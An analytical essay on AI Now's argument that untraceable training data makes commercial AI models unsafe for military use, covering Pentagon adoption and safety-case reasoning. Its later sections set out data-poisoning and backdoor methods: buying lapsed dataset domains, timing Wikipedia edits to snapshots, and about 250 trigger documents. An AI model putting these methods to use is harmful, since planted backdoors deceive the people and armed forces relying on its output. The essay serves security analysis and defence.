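# Untraceable training data as an argument against military use of commercial AI models

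## How foundation models are trained and how they came into military use

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a very large body of data and that others then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are examples. Companies built them for the open market, and the US Defense Department now runs several of them on its own networks, including some classified ones.

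In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, argue against military use of commercial AI models. They say the models rely on so much untraceable data and labour that an adversary could have tampered with them undetected, and that personal information in the training data could help an adversary's intelligence work. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how a model is made and who sees its data in the process.

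### From web page to trained model

Most training data comes from the web. Developers gather the text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save a copy of each page they reach, or use collections that others have made. They also use other material, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts it by origin: licensed archives from publishers and online platforms, records of how customers use the developer's products, text that paid workers write, and synthetic data, which is text generated by another AI model.

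A crawler typically records each page's address, its content and the time of the visit, so the operator knows where a text appeared on a certain day but not necessarily who wrote it. Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, who made it and what has happened to it since. The quality of this record varies enormously within one corpus (the whole body of training text). A newspaper's licensed archive can come with a contract, a byline and a publication date, while a paragraph from a web forum comes with an address and a username that could belong to anyone.

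Next, filtering software strips out menus and advertisements, drops pages that look like spam, removes near-duplicates and scores the remaining text for quality. Engineers write the rules and read samples of what gets through. The developer then knows its rules and roughly how much text remains, but its record of where the text came from is usually worse than before. If the same article appears on forty sites, the software keeps one copy, which may not be the original.

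In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text from trillions of words. The result is a very long list of numbers, called weights, none of which is labeled with a source document. The developer still has the training text and can search it for a given phrase, but nobody has read all of it. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words.

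In post-training, the developer tunes the pretrained model with chosen examples and with feedback from people or other models. This data is far smaller than the pretraining data and is deliberately selected, so a developer could in principle record who wrote or rated every item. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether developers do this, since contractors do much of the work. Synthetic examples are harder to trace because their provenance includes both the model that generated them and that model's training data.

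The military customer then receives the finished model. Khlaaf and colleagues describe laboratories working with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data, which is a further, small round of training. The customer knows the fine-tuning data well because it supplied them, but for the earlier training data it depends on what the developer knows and is willing to share.

### Why the authors stay unknown

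A developer could later fill in most of the missing author names for the licensed part of the corpus, but few for the web part. A web address identifies a server, but it can't reliably identify the writer. One encyclopedia page may have hundreds of editors, most of them pseudonymous, and a product page may be machine-generated and have no author at all. People copy text without credit. Sites change hands, and pages change after the crawl, so a later check may find different text from what the model learned from. Even a correct name wouldn't show whether the author meant harm, which is what a military buyer most wants to know.

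Engineers in other fields expect much more traceability than foundation models offer. Khlaaf and colleagues define traceability as the tracking and documenting of all artefacts throughout development and manufacturing, and they call it a core requirement of military and safety-critical systems. When an aircraft bolt cracks, for example, the manufacturer can use its records to identify the batch of steel and every other aircraft with bolts from that batch. A developer whose model misbehaves has no comparable way to trace the behaviour to the web page it came from. Some methods can estimate which documents influenced an answer, but these estimates are considerably weaker evidence than manufacturing records.

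The gap matters for security because of two kinds of tampering. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Suppose a government fills the web with pages that describe one of its missile launchers as a farm vehicle, and a model trained on those pages repeats the error. Anyone who asked the model about the launcher might notice this crude form of poisoning. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model shows the hidden behaviour only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. A hypothetical model with a backdoor might summarise field reports correctly until a certain code name appears, and then leave out every mention of tanks. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, and an insider could also create one by altering the model's weights directly.

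### What developers disclose

Developers know more about their training data than they publish. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For some time the requirement had almost no effect. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary available as of 12 January 2026 and found five, none of them from a major provider. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI and Google for including only very brief descriptions of training data in the documentation for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

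*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the AI Accountability Lab's count when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, and two of the three researchers behind the January count work there. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI all had summaries by then, though the researchers found some of them by accident, and OpenAI's was in a general help page about the AI Act. The newest figures, in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, are 80 summaries found and 46 models for which the lab could find none. The lab still describes much of the summaries' content as vague or incomplete.

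A complete summary would not settle the military question either. Lawmakers wrote the duty mainly for copyright holders and others with rights to enforce, and Blankvoort and colleagues quote the Act's standard that the summary be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The form covers the kinds of source used (public datasets, crawled sites, user data, synthetic data and so on) and the removal of illegal content. A reader can learn that a company crawled the web, but not who wrote the pages.

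The best source for comparing companies is still the index by Wan and colleagues, which scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquires data, and five concern properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages. The models it assessed date from the first half of 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are better evidence of company habits than of any product now on sale.

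| Developer (model) | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 17% | 0% |
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but some of that drop may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. IBM's result undercuts any claim that a company cannot describe its data and stay in business. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mostly to choice, with copyright lawsuits as one reason for silence. IBM's full marks still fall far short of traceability, because companies need to disclose only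 the five largest sources of each kind, and someone who wanted to poison a corpus could use a smaller one.

California also has a disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain personal information. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, the law exempts systems that a developer makes for military purposes and offers only to federal bodies, so it may not require any public disclosure for a special defence version of a commercial model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) also finds no clear way to enforce the law.

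All of this concerns public information. A government can ask for more in a contract, so low scores don't prove that the Defense Department knows as little as the public does, but they do mean that outsiders can't check.

### How the models reached military networks

AI Now is worried about the use of foundation models for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Khlaaf and colleagues give the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can watch an area for long periods and also attack. When they wrote in October 2024, much of the connection between foundation models and ISTAR was still marketing. They cite a Microsoft pitch for the image generator DALL-E as a battlefield aid, and a contractor, Primer, that advertised automatic targeting reports drawn from open sources. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh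 Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were not recommended for operations.

The department as a whole, by contrast, adopted commercial models. In the summer of 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, over AI Now's objections. In December 2025, the department introduced GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. The department counted more than 1.3 million users in the first five months, according to MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms*. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

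The Maven Smart System is much closer to ISTAR than a chat portal for office work is. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the system, which *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and merging intelligence. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

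Anthropic's Claude was for a time among the few commercial models in classified use, largely through Maven. That ended when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over which uses the contract should allow. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers for its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry some of its most sensitive information. The suppliers are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Officials mentioned combining data and supporting decisions but gave no detail on how the tools would work in practice, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

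Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the clearest confirmation that general-purpose commercial models run inside Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence and command, when he spoke to reporters on the record on 10 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster.

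The evidence that these models have been used in combat is weaker. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* states that the military used Anthropic's models during the 2026 conflict with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but it cites no source for either claim. Michael's remarks make combat use plausible, since he also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". That is an inference, though, and it doesn't establish what the model did, which matters because a tool that translates intercepted messages carries a different risk from one that proposes targets.

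Outsiders have had less information since then. In the autumn of 2026 the office in charge of Maven became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across government. Its new website lists two officials, while the old one listed many. One unnamed source told Vincent in November that Maven's programme director had left, but Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who held the post.

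## What the AI Now researchers claim, premise by premise

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote *Mind the Gap* because they thought AI policy focused on the wrong weapons. In 2024 much of the debate was about whether a chatbot could help somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A US executive order required developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and some experts wanted limits on the release of model weights. Khlaaf and colleagues reply that almost no existing model crossed that threshold, that attackers can extract training data without the weights, and that neither measure covers the military's own use of AI for surveillance and targeting. In their view, chips and neural networks are familiar technology and the training data sets an AI system apart, so they look for the danger in the data.

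The paper makes two arguments, one about sabotage and one about personal data. It alternates between them, but they start from different facts and support different conclusions.

### The argument from sabotage

The paper doesn't number its steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Military and safety-critical systems need traceability, because it takes a full record of development to guarantee that nobody has compromised the system along the way.
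2. Commercial foundation models lack traceability for their data, much of which comes from unknown sources on the web.
3. They also lack it for labour, meaning the people who write, select and rate that data.
4. An adversary could use either gap to plant a backdoor or make the model worse at its job.
5. No existing defence reliably stops such attacks.
6. Therefore nobody can guarantee that a commercial model is free of compromise.
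7. Therefore it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models.

Khlaaf and colleagues also consider the people who help train a model, whereas most discussion of human control over military AI concerns the officer who approves or rejects its recommendations. A contractor who rates answers during post-training could give malicious or careless scores, and the model would learn from them. This gap looks easier to close than the one in web data, since a defence contract could require the developer to vet its raters and keep records of their work.

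The paper's claim about the data relies on published demonstrations that an attacker can get malicious examples into web-scale datasets. Its weakest step is the claim that no defence works. Khlaaf and colleagues write that several approaches have been tried "to no avail", and that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. But the study they cite for the failed defences is a 2022 paper on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and that is a different problem from a planted backdoor. The best-known transferable attacks are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a finished model to ignore its restrictions. A jailbreak would work just as well on a model whose training documents all came from known, trusted authors. This evidence supports a general worry about the security of language models, but it is little help to a buyer trying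 to judge what untraceable training data might contain.

### The argument from personal data

The other argument goes like this:

1. The training data of commercial models often includes personal information about civilians, which companies scraped from the web or obtained through data brokers.
2. Such information is useful for intelligence and surveillance, even if somebody first collected it to sell advertising.
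3. Users can get the information, or conclusions that depend on it, out of a model, and no known method reliably prevents this.
4. Adversaries can use commercial models too.
5. Therefore commercial models spread surveillance and targeting capabilities to adversaries, and controls on computing power or on the sale of data leave this route open.
6. Therefore it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models.

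This conclusion is about how companies should train models for all users, and it gives the Pentagon almost no reason to avoid using them. If US forces stopped using commercial models, a foreign intelligence service could still query the public version of ChatGPT.

The argument does bear on a military buyer in one situation, when the military adds its own data. Suppose an intelligence unit fine-tunes a commercial model on its reports about informants. If training-data extraction works on that model, anyone who can query it might recover some of the reports' contents. The buyer then has to know who can send queries and who can see the answers. Khlaaf and colleagues add that the public can use the commercial models that military versions are built on, so an adversary can practise on a very similar model.

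The third step also combines two risks that ought to be separate, that a model has memorised personal data and that it can infer personal details from material a user supplies. The paper describes somebody who fed the results of a commercial face-recognition service into a language model, which then inferred a stranger's name, job and other details. The service had found the relevant web addresses, so the model only had to be good at reading and didn't need to have memorised anything about the stranger. Removing personal data from its training set would not have prevented this, and a law requiring the removal would leave an adversary with a very capable tool for sorting through data acquired elsewhere.

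### What the paper asks for

Khlaaf and colleagues end with five considerations for policymakers:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a source of national-security risk.
2. Require traceability for any military AI system, together with established security methods such as secure development pipelines.
3. Assess whether military-exclusive models can be built without commercial sources, whether they would be more accurate, and whether they would protect sensitive intelligence.
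4. Restrict the flow of citizens' sensitive data to adversaries, and extend the restriction to models trained on that data.
5. Address the threat to human rights when a government trains models on data bought from brokers that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Limits on the purposes for which agencies may collect and use such data are one possible answer.

None of these is a call for armed forces to stop using commercial models. The traceability mandate comes closest, since today's commercial models would presumably fail it. Khlaaf and colleagues ask only for an assessment of military-exclusive models, and they conclude that it "may be necessary" to separate military AI from commercial models and to keep personal data out of those models. In its web summary of the paper, AI Now makes the stronger claim that separate systems "will be necessary".

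Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-exclusive models "would not remediate against the inaccuracies" of neural networks, and that an adversary who could observe such a model's outputs might still extract its training data. Separating military models from commercial ones would help against sabotage through web text or commercial contractors, but a military's model would still make things up, and it might leak more valuable secrets because its training data would be more sensitive.

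### The argument restated as a missing safety case

Two of the three authors returned to the subject in April 2025. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using safety engineering terms while stripping them of their meaning. They define a risk threshold as the level of risk above which somebody must act and below which society may accept the risk. They define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. They place both concepts in a tradition that includes MIL-STD-882, the Defense Department's standard for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the rest to an acceptable level.

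The safety case for a hypothetical tool that translates intercepted messages for analysts would start from a claim about how often the tool may contribute to a serious mistake. Engineers would list how this could happen, such as through a mistranslated noun, a dropped message or deliberate tampering, and give evidence that each risk is low enough. They would test both whether the tool meets its specification and whether it works in the field, with the radio noise and dialects that analysts encounter. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate the possible thresholds with Safety Integrity Levels, a formal scale of expected safety performance. A system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and 0.001% to 0.01% at the highest.

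In this version, untraceable data is one hazard among many, and the standard of proof is lower. The 2024 paper required a guarantee that nobody had compromised any part of the pipeline. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the aim of safety engineering as freedom from intolerable risk, with the remaining risk as low as is reasonably practicable. A supplier that couldn't say who wrote its training data might in principle still pass if other evidence showed that the risk was below the threshold.

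This scheme works badly for sabotage, though, because a failure rate measures how often a model fails in ordinary use, and an enemy who controls a trigger can choose when it fails. A model could translate a million routine messages almost perfectly and fail on the one that announced an attack. To guard against sabotage, a buyer needs evidence about who could have tampered with the model, or a test that finds backdoors directly. The restated argument still depends on traceability here, though it no longer requires a perfect record of everything.

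Khlaaf and Myers West are most persuasive when they criticize general-purpose testing. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. AI companies, however, often support claims about their models with puzzle-solving benchmarks and red-teaming. Good results can't establish that a model is fit to pick out targets, because such tests don't specify that task or the relevant harm. Khlaaf and Myers West say the Defense Department made the same mistake with Task Force Lima, its group for evaluating foundation models, which assessed general capabilities before a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it.

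The AI Now researchers are less persuasive when they refuse to compare a model with the person who would otherwise do the work, on the grounds that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. It does, but a commander who is short of Arabic translators may have to choose between machine translation and unread messages, and the errors of the available humans are surely relevant to that choice. The researchers' point about chains of AI systems is stronger. If a mistranslation feeds a program that recommends targets, and another program uses the recommendation to estimate civilian casualties, the final number can look precise even though it depends on a mistranslated word.

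### The 2025 awards

On 14 July, the Pentagon office responsible for awards to four frontier developers announced them as a way to "address critical national security challenges" (CDAO, 2025). Khlaaf criticised the awards in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescale of these contracts, and judged from public information that the four models would probably miss the usual defence thresholds. She considered commercial models a "much more significant safety and security threat" than purpose-built military ones, and listed poisoned web data and "sleeper agents" (models with a backdoor) among the dangers.

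Her example of a compromised model was Grok, which had recently praised Hitler. She attributed this to a change xAI had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The episode is good evidence that a supplier can alter a model's behaviour after training and that a buyer should control updates, but it isn't evidence about training data.

An unnamed defence official told DefenseScoop that the department would assess the risks during prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Khlaaf accepted that experimental and research contracts may not need formal testing, but argued that contracts meant for critical national security problems do need it. Later events support her argument. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents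 obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks.

The same contracts require the companies to forecast the risks of frontier models, including their own. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. The AI Now Institute summarises her September 2026 *Nature* op-ed as a call to give AI companies the kind of independent oversight that aviation and banking have. The Pentagon may have asked for more than these forecasts. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it.

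Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and is not part of AI Now, shares Khlaaf's worry about the data. He asked DefenseScoop what would happen if China had had access to it and the model produced the opposite of the right answer, adding, "Who knows that?" His question isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with a model. His remedy is milder than separation. He thought companies should share their test results and the government should run its own tests. He also thought it would be "a big deal" if the government had the weights, because it could then examine far more than a model's answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share its weights.

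### Who has to prove what

Strictly speaking, the argument from sabotage establishes that nobody has shown commercial models to be safe. It does not establish that they are unsafe. Khlaaf and colleagues cite demonstrations that attacks are possible, but no case in which an adversary poisoned a commercial model that an armed force then used. A missing record makes sabotage harder to rule out without making it any likelier to have happened. (It might tempt an attacker who expects never to be caught, but that is a further claim and would need its own evidence.)

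This may be enough in defence procurement, although it would be a serious weakness in most debates. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the burden of proof in procurement is on whoever wants to field the system. They say regulators often grant approval on the basis of a safety case, so a system without one doesn't get approved. Under this rule, an official who lacks evidence can refuse a model without first finding a backdoor in it.

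The Pentagon doesn't follow the rule as firmly as this suggests. Traceability is among its ethical principles for AI, but according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, those principles are voluntary and the department has given itself ways around them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported in 2026 that the department had sharply cut its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians. It also questioned whether the Pentagon has the data to check proprietary systems properly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for more risk-taking to create an "AI-first" force. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore describing how defence assurance is supposed to work, whereas a critic in today's Pentagon may well have to show that a model is dangerous before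 anyone will hold it back.

According to The Intercept, the Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because of a contract dispute over domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026. The decision had nothing to do with where training data came from.

Khlaaf and colleagues ask for a guarantee in the 2024 paper, a standard that excludes far too much. It would rule out every computer that armed forces use, because none of them can guarantee that every chip and software library is free of tampering. Khlaaf and colleagues could reply that engineers can at least read suspicious software line by line, while nobody can read a model's weights that way. This is a fair reply, and it makes missing records a bigger problem for models than for ordinary code. It justifies asking for better evidence about models, but it doesn't justify demanding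 certainty.

Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that there is no agreed risk threshold for AI. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to set one, as they say democratic institutions did for nuclear power, and they expect this to take years or even decades. An official who must decide this year can only use the threshold for the larger system that would contain the model. That threshold should be very demanding for a targeting system, but a tool that drafts job advertisements may not have one.

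Refusing a model also carries risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* says strategists face two competing risks when they adopt new technology, only one of which is overestimating it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject as unsubstantiated the argument that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. But their own method weighs risks against benefits, so weaker evidence should be enough to approve a useful, low-stakes tool. Khlaaf resists this too, and told DefenseScoop that small errors in administrative work can accumulate and eventually affect intelligence or operational decisions. That is plausible for a tool that summarises field reports but rather far-fetched for one that sorts IT tickets, so a buyer would have to trace where the output goes.

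### Gospel, Lavender and the missing precedent

The 2024 paper draws on evidence from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used the AI systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy in its targeting decisions. Khlaaf and colleagues write that all three systems depend on personal information and that their errors contributed to a significant civilian death toll. The Israel-based publication +972 reported that Lavender had an error rate of nearly 10%, according to Defense One. Khlaaf told Defense One that being in a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member could count against a person, which shows how a system can treat a weak correlation as grounds for an attack.

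The researchers acknowledge, however, that these systems are "not foundation models themselves". Defense One mistakenly described Lavender and Where's Daddy as foundation models. The distinction matters a lot for an argument about commercial training data. Gospel and Lavender show that an armed force may act on unreliable predictions about people, and that personal data makes such predictions possible. They don't show that web text corrupted a model or that a commercial model caused the error. If anything, they show the risks of systems built for military purposes, which fits the researchers' concession that military-exclusive models would be inaccurate too.

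In the same Defense One article, Whittaker said that one reason Ukraine can't build its own Lavender is that it lacks detailed surveillance data on the whole Russian population. This supports the claim that personal data is valuable for targeting. But Ukraine can use commercial models, and if those models supplied that kind of data, the shortage would be less of an obstacle. Her example suggests that surveillance records are much more useful to an armed force than whatever a chatbot has retained about the people in them.

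Foundation models have since been used in targeting work, which fills part of the gap. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Israel's use of them to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite their poor accuracy in Arabic. Khlaaf said on Democracy Now! in August 2026 that a model had confused a payment with a payload while translating messages that informed target lists. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Claude's uses included "target identification". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

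These cases are much closer to what the 2024 paper warned about, but the known failures among them are mistakes. Nobody has reported sabotage, and a model with a complete record of its training data could have mistranslated the same word. Suppliers themselves admit that reliability is a problem. In an interview excerpt carried by WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), Amodei said that current systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, although he supports other military uses.

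Khlaaf's own emphasis has moved in this direction. In a statement on the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, she wrote that scrutiny should focus on the inaccuracy of generative AI, which she said is often right only about 50% of the time. Accuracy varies so much between tasks that a single figure is of little use to a buyer. But a buyer can measure a model's accuracy on the job in question, and a model that fails that test is unfit for the job whoever wrote its training data.

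## Judging whether poisoned data could enter training

The argument from sabotage depends on an adversary who can get material into a training set without the developer noticing. Researchers used to assume that the attacker already controlled part of the data, and study what the model learned from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) concluded that an outsider with a small budget and no inside knowledge could get material into a training set.

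An outsider might get poisoned data into training by taking over a web address that a dataset already lists, editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it, publishing on the open web and waiting for a crawler, or taking a job writing or rating post-training examples. The evidence that this could work is fairly good for web text and images but thin for hired workers.

### Web addresses that change hands

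Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Dataset makers favour this format because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. However, a picture can change between the day somebody compiles the list and the day a developer downloads from it. Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this gap "split-view poisoning".

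Website owners rent their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the name and every address under it. Carlini and colleagues checked how much of ten popular datasets sat on lapsed domains that were for sale. About $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 pictures, or the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. For $1,000, the share a buyer could control ranged from at least 0.01% to 0.61% across the datasets in the paper's table, although its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable than newer ones, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

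The researchers then tested whether poisoning such small shares of the data affects a model. They trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total), all from domains that someone could have bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of attempts the model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. When they aimed instead to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

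A military buyer of image-recognition software should take this attack seriously, since someone hiding a missile launcher would benefit from a model that misidentifies it. But the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work in that case, because it succeeded on one particular picture, and a drone would see the launcher from a new angle each time.

Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests they received, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. This is mildly reassuring about two image datasets in 2022, but we can infer little from it about the text corpora used to train today's chatbots.

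Those corpora are also less exposed to this trick because much of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves. A new owner of a domain can't change what the archive has already saved. Several makers of image datasets have since adopted a check that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and publishes complete copies of itself twice a month. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when a page is copied stays in that copy, even after editors correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this weakness "frontrunning".

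"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined 18 months of Wikipedia edit records. Articles were copied into snapshots so regularly that an outsider could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. Roughly a third of corrections took longer than an hour. From these findings, the paper estimates that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could have entered a snapshot in poisoned form. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they say that limits on editing and bans on offenders would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

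Wikipedia editions in 22 of the 35 languages examined were easier to poison than the English one, with a median estimate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia, because less other text is available. An intelligence service that wants a model for an uncommon language is therefore relying on the part of the training data that outsiders can influence most easily.

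English Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Whether that is enough for an attacker depends on how many documents the attack needs.

### How many documents an attack needs

Until recently, researchers expressed the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data. A typical experiment gave the attacker 0.1%, which would mean millions of documents in a large corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

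The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

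The researchers tried to make models write normally until they saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. They measured the result with perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

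Souly and colleagues conclude that larger models may be easier to poison than smaller ones, because a bigger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant documents while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

The researchers put the poisoned documents at about 1,680 tokens each and 420,000 in all, only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. If the number of poisoned documents stayed the same for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a more realistic size for a large commercial model, their share would fall to about 0.000003%, or one token in 36 million.

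This extrapolates well past the sizes that anyone tested, because 15 trillion tokens is nearly 60 times the largest training run in the study. To show how much the conclusion depends on the extrapolation, the table lists what an attacker would need for a corpus of that size under three assumptions, with documents of the same length throughout.

| Assumption | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus |
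|---|---|---|---|
| The count stays at 250 | 250 | 420,000 | 0.000003% |
| The share stays as in the 13-billion-parameter model | About 14,000 | 24 million | 0.00016% |
| The attacker needs 0.1%, as earlier studies assumed | About 9 million | 15 billion | 0.1% |

If the pattern breaks down just above 13 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned documents must then grow in proportion to the corpus, the attacker needs about 14,000 documents. A lone vandal might struggle to produce that many, but a government could write them in an afternoon with a language model. A buyer's concern about states therefore holds even if the count doesn't stay constant, because the old figure of 0.1% was far too high, at least for a backdoor this simple.

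### What further clean training changed

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, which was possible because its makers had published its intermediate versions. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which the researchers varied between 0.1% and 5%.

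Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on only clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they had only three cases to compare and declined to draw a general rule from them.

This is encouraging for defenders, but the researchers measured the decay on the language-switching backdoor, not on the models poisoned with 250 gibberish documents. The study therefore can't show how much clean text would remove the gibberish backdoor, or whether any amount would. The researchers also stopped before post-training, so these results don't show whether a backdoor would survive that stage.

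### Why gibberish is an easy case

A model that lapses into gibberish is a nuisance, but the user notices at once. The gibberish could still hurt an armed force if the trigger were, say, the name of a new enemy weapon, because the model would then fail on exactly the reports that mattered. Khlaaf and colleagues worry about sabotage that is harder to notice, such as a summary that leaves out the tanks mentioned in a report. Souly and colleagues did not test anything like this.

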